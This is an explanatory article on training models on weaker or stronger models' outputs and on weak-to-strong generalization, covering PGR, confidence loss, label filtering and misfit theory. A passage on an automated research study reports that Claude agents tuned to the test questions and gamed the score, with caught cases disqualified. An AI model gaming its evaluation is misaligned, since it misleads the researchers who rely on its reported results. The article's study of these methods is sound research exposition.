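# Training on data from weaker or stronger models, and whether it makes the trained model more capable

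## What does it mean to train a model on a weaker or stronger model's data?

Developers of large language models often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This output may be answers to questions, worked solutions, or the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. The stronger model is the one that is more capable on the task in question, and size is only a rough guide to that. Often the teacher is stronger, as when a company wants a small, cheap model to approach the skill of a large one. In other cases the teacher is weaker, either because a small model costs less to run or because researchers want a stand-in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

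The practice is common. In *The Policy Gradient, Bias, and Variance of OPD*, Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports that the developers of three recent language models, Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, all used some version of it. It is less clear what the student gains, particularly when the teacher is the weaker model and its data contain mistakes the student might not have made on its own.

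### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing, which gives it general capacities such as language use, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. In the usual supervised form, each example pairs a prompt with a target text, and each update makes the model more likely to produce that text in response to the prompt.

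Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no target text. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a loop in which the model receives a question and generates several candidate solutions. A verifier, typically a program, scores each solution 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the update makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This suits mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass tests, but not requests for good advice, which no program can mark. For those requests, developers use a second model, trained on human preferences, to give the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) cautions that such a learned score is an approximation with flaws that the model in training can exploit.

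Checkable rewards also have drawbacks. Each update requires new solutions from the model being trained, so larger models need more compute. The rewards also give little feedback, because a long solution that fails gets a zero with no indication of which line was wrong.

### What a teacher can supply

The simplest training data a teacher model can provide is a label, which is one answer per question, such as true or false, a chess move, or the better of two replies. A written solution also includes the steps that lead to the answer. Token probabilities provide still more information. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and Song and Zheng (2026) stress in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that these probabilities also score the alternatives that weren't chosen. A teacher that gives 55% to one answer and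 45% to another produces the same label as a teacher that is certain of the first answer, but quite different probabilities. Developers need only the teacher's text to train on labels and solutions, but to train on probabilities they need access to the teacher's internal scores and, in the standard methods, a teacher and student with the same vocabulary.

Distillation is the general name for training a student to match a teacher's outputs or token probabilities. To say how well they match, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a student distribution *p* and a teacher distribution *q* over the vocabulary, *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes it as

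$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens *v*. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.5 and 0.5. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. If the two distributions were identical it would be zero.

Swapping student and teacher in the same example changes the KL divergence to about 0.51. With the student first, as in the formula, the measure is called reverse KL, and it penalises the student for putting probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. With the teacher first, it is called forward KL, and it penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. The two measures favour different students when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng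 fit a student distribution with one peak to a teacher distribution with two. Forward KL spreads the student across both peaks and the low-probability region between them, whereas reverse KL concentrates it on one peak. KL divergence is also used as a penalty that keeps a student close to its own starting point during training.

Some of a teacher's written solutions are wrong. Where the correct answers are available, developers can have the teacher write several solutions to each problem and keep only those whose final answer matches the known one. This is answer filtering, and it relies on the same check that *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for reinforcement learning. Filtering makes a weak teacher look much better than it is. A teacher that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has about a 65% chance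 of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and the student sees only the solutions that pass the filter. The student is therefore learning partly from the answer key. The filter also keeps solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

### Whose text the student learns from

In off-policy training the student learns from text that came from somewhere else, such as a file of the teacher's solutions. In on-policy training the student produces the text itself and then receives a score for it. (Policy is the term in reinforcement learning for a model seen as a rule for choosing its next action, here its next token.)

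In off-policy distillation, the student trains only on partial solutions written by its teacher. If it later makes an early mistake that the teacher would never have made, it has to continue from a position its training did not cover, and the errors can compound. Song and Zheng trace this concern to older work on imitation learning, where a small error rate ε on the expert's own positions can, in the worst case, produce a total error that grows as ε times the square of the number of steps. Querying the expert at the positions the learner reaches reduces this worst-case growth, provided that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

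On-policy distillation applies that remedy to language models. The student writes the text, and the teacher scores each token by computing the probability it would have given that token. The student loses reward wherever its own probability was higher. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach and being told only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions a novice seldom reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each move the novice makes.

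On-policy distillation can work very well with a strong teacher. Thinking Machines Lab cites the Qwen3 developers' results on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. A student that scored 55.0% after off-policy distillation rose to 67.6% with reinforcement learning, which took 17,920 hours of processor time, and to 74.4% with on-policy distillation, which took 1,800. These figures come from one model family and exclude the processor time for the initial off-policy distillation, but the difference is tenfold, so they could be considerably off without changing which method took less. With a weak teacher, the same dense feedback has drawbacks as well as benefits, because the penalty vanishes only when the student behaves exactly as the teacher does.

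### The three-run comparison

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, introduced the experiment that most later work on weak teachers copies or adapts. It consists of three training runs on one task:

1. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher, and its answers on a fresh set of questions are the weak labels.
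2. They fine-tune a strong model on those weak labels, errors included. This is the student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

All three then sit the same test, which the researchers mark against correct answers. If the student scores above the teacher, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred. To express how much of it there was, Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

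$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher. It is also unstable when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 62%, a one-point change in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5, so a PGR means little without the three scores used to calculate it.

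A PGR above 0 is surprising because the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's answers, including the mistakes. If the teacher gets 60 of 100 questions right, a student that had learned to reproduce its answers perfectly would get the same 60 right. To score 75, the student has to depart from the teacher's answers on at least 15 questions, even though it was trained to match them. Burns and colleagues write that, with unlimited data, simple training on weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. Yet their students beat their teachers in nearly every setting they tried, though by very uneven margins.

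### Three meanings of "more capable"

Saying that such training made a student more capable can mean that the student is now better than its teacher, better than it was before the training, or as good as it would have been if trained on correct labels. PGR compares the student with its teacher and with a model trained on correct labels, but its formula doesn't include the student's score before the training.

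The omission can hide a loss. Suppose the teacher is again at 60%, the student at 75% and the ceiling at 90%, but the strong model already scored 80% with a decent prompt and no fine-tuning. The student beats its teacher by 15 points and PGR is still 0.5, yet training has lowered the model's score by 5 points. With a strong teacher, the opposite is usual. A student that climbs from 40% to 70% under a teacher at 85% has gained 30 points but is still worse than its teacher.

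This loss has been observed in practice. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 with a smaller teacher that scored 51.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to roughly 50%, slightly below the teacher's. They avoided the loss by transferring only the change that reinforcement learning had made in the weak model.

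How much the starting score matters depends on the model. Burns and colleagues tested their strong models on seven language tasks using only a prompt. Most sizes did poorly, but for the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples came close to full fine-tuning on many of the tasks. If a small model scores near chance before training and beats its teacher afterward, it has almost certainly improved. A large model that a good prompt already brings near its ceiling can beat its teacher without improving, so a positive PGR is weak evidence that the fine-tuning added anything.

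The "before" score is unreliable because it depends on how well the researchers prompted the untrained model. The strong ceiling is the score from one fine-tuning run on correct labels, so it may also be lower than the model's best.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching a new one

Burns and colleagues' explanation for the oddity is that a strong model may already have the relevant ability from pretraining, in which case the weaker model's labels only need to indicate which ability to use. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching the model a skill it lacks.

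*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" The model could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". If the examiner wants a number, a model that can add but gives another kind of reply scores zero, just like a model that cannot add. Training reveals the difference, because one worked example may be enough to teach the first model which reply the examiner wants, but it will not teach the second model to add.

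Their measure, excess description length, quantifies this. It starts with the model's loss on each training example just before training on it, measured in bits, which is higher when the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The finished model's average loss on new questions is subtracted from each of these losses, and the differences are added up. Suppose the loss begins at 2 bits per label and ends at 0.1. If a single example causes the whole drop, the model has absorbed 1.9 bits. If the drop is gradual and takes 10,000 examples, the total is about 9,500 bits. Random labels give a total near zero however long training lasts, because nothing in them carries over to new questions.

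The experiments fit this distinction. *Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to several model families, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits the number of adjustable parameters, and finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovers up to half of the difference in performance between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. This fraction is measured from the model's own score before fine-tuning, so it is not a PGR. Changing so few parameters can hardly teach the model a new skill, but it could plausibly elicit one the model already has.

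If elicitation needs so little, a teacher that is wrong 40% of the time may still show the student which task is intended, since most of its labels fit that task. But a student that lacks the skill would have to learn it from the labels, and a weak teacher's labels can demonstrate only as much of the skill as the teacher has.

Researchers disagree about whether training gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using the ones it has, even for reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a teacher model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem and need only one success. This suggests that the training mostly makes the model quicker to produce solutions it could already find. That would make sense, because a model that never produces a correct solution gets no reward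 to learn from. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that rewarding sub-tasks the model can already solve can produce chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. These positions are closer than they sound. If a model can perform each of ten steps but almost never completes all ten in a row, such training can let it solve problems it couldn't solve in practice before, without teaching it any new step.

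## How far does a strong model surpass the weak labels it is trained on?

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues first measured how far a strong model surpasses its weak labels, and found that it depended heavily on the task. They used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The "GPT-2-level" teacher in their main results is a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability, not GPT-2 itself.

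The experiments covered language questions, chess and reward modelling. The language questions came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted to a yes-or-no format where guessing scores 50%. For chess, the model received the moves of a game up to a puzzle position and had to give the best next move. For reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chat assistant replies a person had preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT.

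On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level teacher. PGR rose with the size of both the teacher and the student, and it was above 0.2 even when very weak teachers were paired with far larger students.

In chess, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew for any given teacher. It could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest teachers. Some students with much weaker teachers performed worse than the same model without fine-tuning, a loss that PGR doesn't show.

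Reward modelling had the lowest PGR, roughly 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even for models of similar size. This matters more than the chess result because developers rely on reward models to score responses that no program can check. Burns and colleagues raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2 by adding a round of next-token training on the conversations and replies, without the preference labels. They gave the ceiling model the same extra round, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have taught the student something its weak teacher could not.

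All of these models had been trained on large amounts of human writing, which probably included material close to the test questions. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with images. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6%. The students were networks that had learned from images without any labels, and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of them. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a better one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The better student gained more accuracy over AlexNet but has the lower PGR, 0.42 against 0.58, because the gap between AlexNet's score and its ceiling was larger.

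### Training the student to trust its own answers

Ordinary training penalises every departure from the teacher's label, including the departures that would have been correct. Burns and colleagues added a second term, the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for committing to its own current answer:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

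Here *f*(*x*) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on question *x*, and *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*) is the teacher's probability. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for the distance between a prediction and its target. The symbol with the hat is the student's own prediction, rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. The researchers reset *t* for each batch of questions so that exactly half the answers round to "yes", which uses the fact that the two answers are equally common.

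Together, the two terms train the student toward a blend of the teacher's answer and its own. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.35, so the student trains toward "no" although its teacher favoured "yes". Once α passes 0.5, the blend always favours the student's answer, however sure the teacher is. The teacher's labels count most at the beginning, because α starts at zero and climbs over the first fifth of training to its maximum, which was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

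The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and the largest student. The paper gives "about half" as the typical PGR for GPT-2-level teachers, well above 0.25, so the size of the improvement depends on which baseline is used. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. Where it helped, it mainly made the student copy fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

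The method needs a small set of possible answers and a good estimate of how often each one is right, which rules out most written work. It also needs the student's answers to be better than the teacher's by the time α is high. In preliminary trials, more generic ways to stop a model fitting noise, including stronger weight decay and dropout, made no significant difference.

### Several small steps instead of one large one

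Since the chess students did well across small gaps between teacher and student and badly across large ones, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping. A small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the next size up, with two intermediate models before the largest student. Accuracy kept rising as the student grew, whereas it had levelled off when the small model labelled puzzles for the student directly.

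Bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. This makes sense given the earlier results, because PGR on those tasks had not fallen as the gap between teacher and student widened. Bootstrapping addresses failures caused by too large a gap, and reward modelling failed even when the gap was small.

### When the student learns the teacher's errors

How long the student trains also matters. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy, measured against the correct answers, often rose and then began to fall before the student had seen the whole training set once. The student was learning to predict how its teacher would answer new questions, including the teacher's mistakes, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorises examples it has seen many times.

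Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling, compared with training to the end. But finding that point requires correct answers, and the experiment's premise is that nobody has them. When Burns and colleagues instead chose the stopping point by agreement with held-out weak labels, they got only about a third of the benefit on the language tasks.

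If the danger is that the student learns the errors, then how easily it can learn them should matter. To test this, Burns and colleagues flipped enough correct labels to match a real weak model's accuracy, varying only which ones they flipped. In one version they flipped labels at random. In others they flipped the labels on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions a well-trained strong model was least sure about, or the questions it got right with the most confidence.

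All these sets of labels were equally accurate but produced very different students. With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. It quickly learned to get long questions wrong when the errors were on the longest questions. Results were similar in a separate test with simple classifiers. When the student could reproduce the teacher's predictions exactly, it barely improved on the teacher, but when it was trained on labels with random errors at the same rate, it became far more accurate than those labels.

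In the most extreme version, the researchers added a sentence to every question that gave away the teacher's answer, so the student could simply copy it. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The gains in the main experiments therefore depend on the weak model's mistakes being hard for the student to predict. This condition may not hold for human supervisors, because a model trained on human writing could find their mistakes much easier to predict.

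### The effect in open models

OpenAI's models were not available to outside researchers, so the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with public ones. The teacher was Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 8B, with eight billion. The team scored each model by how reliably it ranked true statements above false ones. On four of the 25 datasets, every model scored close to perfect, so there was no gap to recover. The student scored higher than its teacher on all of the other 21.

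Almost nothing the team tried improved on plain training. In one experiment, the student relabelled its own training set and a fresh copy of the strong model learned from the new labels, but two rounds of this gave no consistent gain. The team also trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activations and used them either to relabel the data or to remove the 10% of labels that looked most suspicious. Both methods did worse than training on the unchanged data.

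The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but this is weak evidence that it helps, because the probability of a result at least this favourable by chance is about 0.14 under one standard test and 0.08 under another. The result is also consistent with the earlier work, where the confidence loss had little effect between models of about these sizes. EleutherAI suggested that plain training might already bring out nearly everything the strong model has learned about these tasks. Later work on other tasks makes it seem at least as likely that the team had not yet found a method that brings out more.

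### Choosing which weak labels to use

Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels that the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. It stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate, presumably because the benefit of cleaner labels had become too small to make up for the lost data.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found a clearer benefit on mathematics problems, but also a clear drawback. They had the weak model solve each problem ten times and took the most common answer. They measured confidence by the share of attempts that gave this answer, and trained the strong model only on problems where that share was above a chosen threshold.

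With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the teacher and the 70B base model as the student, plain training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, left the student barely ahead of its teacher. The student scored 75.2% and the teacher 74.8%, against a ceiling of 80.4%. Filtering raised the student's score to 80.3%. This increased the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes, from 0.07 to 0.99.

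As Shi and colleagues raised the filter's threshold, the remaining labels became more accurate, but past a certain point the student got worse. The filter was removing the hard problems, because a weak model gives different answers to them on different attempts. The average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability dropped from 10.8% to 4.3%.

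A chess experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that this would be a problem even with perfect labels. They trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. The models improved on average across the test set, but did no better on the hardest puzzles than they had without fine-tuning.

Shi and colleagues then had the newly trained student attempt the hard problems they had discarded. They kept the answers on which its attempts agreed, added them to the training set, and trained the original strong model again on the larger set. This raised the GSM8K score from 80.3% to 81.5%. Without this second filter, the extra data made no difference or lowered the score.

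The final score gives a PGR of 1.2, which would mean weak labels had worked better than correct ones. I would be careful with that figure, because the gap between teacher and ceiling is under six points and 1.2 is the best result from several thresholds. With a different pair of models on harder mathematics, one combination of thresholds had a PGR of 1.27 on 500 test problems but 1.07 on 5,000. The student seems to match the ceiling, but it is much less certain that the student beats it.

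In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used the teacher's internal state, rather than its stated confidence, to judge which of its answers were right. They trained a small network to take the teacher's internal state at the last token of an answer and predict whether the answer was correct. For training, they used a dataset with known answers, such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then applied the network to other multiple-choice datasets and kept the answers it rated most trustworthy.

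These are the average scores, in percent, for the largest student in each of two model families:

| Student | Teacher | Before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Training on the selected labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels for five of the eight students, better results for one and worse results for two. Selection accounted for nearly all of the OLMo2 student's gain, but the Qwen3 student achieved most of its gain with weak labels picked at random.

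Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which they measure from the student's own score before training. This choice matters a lot in the OLMo2 row, where random weak labels improved the student by 0.9 points out of a possible 7.4, a recovery of 12%. PGR for the same run would be 0.83, because PGR starts from the teacher's score, and the student was already 30 points ahead of the teacher before training.

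Selection mattered less on competition mathematics. A teacher that solved only 4.3% of the test problems raised an 8B student's score from 18.9% to 26.0% with no selection beyond matching the mix of difficulty. Selection with trusted answers raised it to 26.6%, and training on correct answers raised it to 27.4%. The network also transferred poorly between formats, such as from multiple choice to chess, so a developer would need known answers to questions reasonably similar to the unanswered ones.

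In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the strong model to estimate the probability that it could answer a question correctly, again using a dataset with correct answers. When the estimate was above 0.8, they trained the model on its own answer. Otherwise, they used the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions.

With GPT-2 as the teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, PGR rose from 0.46 to 0.65 on science questions and from 0.04 to 0.15 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The confidence loss left the student below its teacher on BoolQ, with a PGR of −0.11. With a better teacher, the same loss beat plain training on BoolQ, so how well it works depends on the teacher as well as the task.

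Some of the improvement seems to come simply from extra training on correct answers to other questions. In one control, Lang and colleagues trained the student to predict what it knew, but then ignored the predictions and used the weak labels throughout. With the better teacher, this control produced about three-quarters of the gain on science questions, two-thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on another dataset. The predictions also did not carry over to every subject. A version trained on school science questions was no better than chance at predicting which grade-school mathematics problems the model could solve.

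All of these experiments rely on the assumption that the training questions resemble the ones that matter later. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when they don't, and found that plain training on weak labels often left the strong model worse than its weak teachers. This may be the most worrying result for practical use, since a developer without correct labels for the new questions could not directly detect the decline. The paper's method, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each one while the strong model trains. It beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data and gave more weight to the more accurate teachers.

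### An automated search for better methods

By 2026 researchers had proposed many methods for training strong models on weak labels, most of which worked in some settings and failed in others. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for new methods. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which is closely related to the teacher in EleutherAI's replication, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Some of the test questions came from different datasets than the training questions. The researchers held back two other tasks, judging whether a mathematical solution was correct and judging whether a piece of code was.

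Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand. These were training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, drawing labels from the strong model without a teacher, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. Each agent had its own workspace, could train models and submit predictions for scoring, and shared findings and code through a forum. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. In a comparison run without them, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the best method had a PGR of 0.97.

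That number probably overstates the method. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, which let them tune to the test questions, and they also found ways to game the score, though the researchers disqualified the cases they caught. Results on the tasks held in reserve are better evidence. For each of these tasks, the researchers allowed the settings to change but not the method itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a news post about the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score is about twice what hand-tuning achieved. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code, where it relied on the strong model's poor untrained judgments.

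Wen and colleagues also set broader rules than the original experiment, accepting any method that brought out the strong model's ability, whether or not it worked by generalizing from weak labels. Several of the agents' methods rely heavily on what the strong model had already learned. A PGR of 0.97 is therefore better evidence of how much ability could be brought out of the strong model than of how much the weak labels contributed.

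One of the simple ideas that succeeded was to train the student for two passes on the half of the data that the teacher was most confident about, then for three gentler passes on everything. It had a PGR of 0.68. This method gives the student clean labels early on and avoids the weakness of strict filtering, which permanently discards the hard questions.

Another, which the agents called the EM posterior, had a PGR of 0.78 and treats the weak label as evidence about the right answer. It works as follows:

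1. Ask the untrained strong model which of the two replies is better, several times over, with different wordings and with the replies in both orders. For each version, record how strongly it leans toward one reply. The average lean gives a first estimate of the right answer, and a large spread between versions suggests the estimate is unreliable.
2. For every question, note how confident the teacher was, the strong model's average lean, the spread, and whether the two models agree.
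3. Use these four facts to estimate how often the teacher would give each label if the first reply were really better, and how often if the second were. Since no correct answers are available, choose the estimates that make the whole set of observed weak labels most probable.
4. Combine the strong model's first estimate with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, which weighs each source of evidence by how reliable it is.
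5. Train the student on the resulting probabilities. Then use the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, recompute the probabilities, and train again. The method does this twice.

The fourth step does most of the work. Suppose the strong model puts the probability that reply A is better at 0.7, and the teacher picks B. If on questions like this the teacher picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better, the probability of A becomes

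$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

and the student trains toward A in spite of its teacher. If the teacher were more reliable and picked B only 10% of the time when A was better and 90% when B was, the same calculation would give 0.21, and B would stand. If the teacher's choice carried no information, the result would stay at 0.7. The confidence loss also lets the student overrule its teacher, but it applies the same weight to every question. Here the weight depends on how far the teacher can be trusted on that particular one.

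Finally, the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's news post describes it as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues' technical post identifies it as the EM posterior. I follow the technical post because it is more specific and closer to the work. If it is right, nobody has reported a trial of the 0.97 method at that scale.

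Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step, where the base model chooses between two replies by answering with a single letter. The method needs a strong model that already tends to prefer the right reply, and on this dataset the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Letting it reason before choosing might have produced a stronger signal, but they did not try this.

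## Why does the student not copy all of its teacher's mistakes?

A student that is more accurate than its teacher does not match all the labels it trained on, and it departs from them mostly where those labels are wrong. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but most of their proofs concern models much simpler than a full language model, often a fixed pretrained network with one trainable layer on top. It is therefore important to check how well each explanation fits measurements on real language models.

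### Mistakes the student cannot express

Suppose a student model scores two essays that look the same to it, so it has to give both the same score. Both deserve a 3. If the teacher scores them 4 and 2, the student comes closest to both scores by giving each essay a 3, and the teacher's mistakes cancel out. If the teacher scores them 4 and 4, the student can match both scores exactly, so it copies the mistake.

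*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a general version of this. In its setting, pretraining has given each model a representation, a way of turning an input into a list of numbers. Fine-tuning leaves the student's representation alone and adjusts only a final step, typically a layer that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It sets the weights to minimize the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's, and the difference that remains is called the misfit.

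The simplest case needs only Pythagoras's theorem. Picture every possible way of answering all the questions as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The points the student can reach by changing its weights form a subspace, like a flat sheet inside a room. Assume that the correct answers, *f*, lie on this sheet. The teacher's answers, *t*, are the correct ones plus an error, which splits into a part along the sheet and a part at right angles to it:

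$$t = f + e_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{out}}$$

The point on the sheet nearest to *t* is the one directly below it, *f* + *e*<sub>in</sub>, and this is where the student ends up. No setting of its weights can produce *e*<sub>out</sub>, so that part of the error disappears. By Pythagoras's theorem,

$$\underbrace{\|t - f\|^2}_{\text{teacher's error}} = \underbrace{\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2}_{\text{student's error}} + \underbrace{\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2}_{\text{misfit}}$$

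The student's gain over its teacher is the teacher's error minus its own, which is exactly the misfit.

If a teacher has a squared error of 10, with 9 outside the subspace and 1 inside, the student ends up with an error of 1 and the misfit is 9. If instead 1 is outside and 9 inside, the student ends up with an error of 9 and has gained almost nothing. The two teachers are equally accurate, so a developer cannot work out the student's gain from the teacher's accuracy alone. If the assumptions hold, the developer can work it out from the misfit, and can measure the misfit without correct answers because it compares only the student with the teacher.

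The student's gain can exceed its misfit when there are boundaries on the set of functions it can choose from. Charikar and colleagues require only that this set be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. If the set also contains the correct answers, the gain is always at least as large as the misfit, whatever the teacher is like. In the example of the two essays that deserve a 3, a teacher that scores them 5 and 3 has a total squared error of 4. A student that can give any equal pair of scores answers 4 and 4, with an error of 2 and a misfit of 2, so its gain equals its misfit. If the student cannot give a score above 3.5, it answers 3.5 twice. Its error is then 0.5 and its misfit 2.5, so its gain of 3.5 is larger than its misfit.

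If the correct answers lie outside the set, the gain can fall short of the misfit by an amount that depends on how far outside they are. Using a limited number of weak labels adds a further error, which shrinks as the number of labels grows.

Charikar and colleagues tested the result on artificial data, on predicting properties of molecules, and on scoring essays and French reviews. Gain and misfit stayed close together, though not always as close as the theorem suggests. In their figures for lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), the misfit was larger than the gain for all eight teachers, by 0.04 to 0.17, while the students' errors were between 1.07 and 1.24. In the solubility data, the misfit was larger than the teacher's entire error for four of the eight teachers. Without its extra error terms, the theorem would put the student's error below zero in those four cases,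 so the terms were not small.

One of their experiments also shows that misfit can be large when the student does worse than its teacher. When they swapped the two models, so that the better one taught the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost relative to its teacher. The same reversal happened without a swap when they cut pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the deeper network, which had been the strong model, learned a worse representation than the shallow one. A large misfit therefore means that the student and teacher disagree a lot, and it is a sign that the student has improved on its teacher only if there is some other reason to think that the student has the better representation.

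#### From squared error to language models

Language models and classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy rather than squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and KL divergence. A version of Pythagoras's theorem still holds for this family. For classification, the gain becomes a reduction in cross-entropy, and the misfit becomes the KL divergence between student and teacher.

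The extension requires two changes to ordinary training. The student has to minimise reverse KL, which takes the student's prediction as its first argument, whereas standard cross-entropy takes the teacher's label first. The student's prediction also has to be a weighted average of many simple classifiers. Single logistic classifiers don't form a convex set, because averaging two of them doesn't generally produce another. Averages of *k* classifiers come close to forming one, with a remaining error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*.

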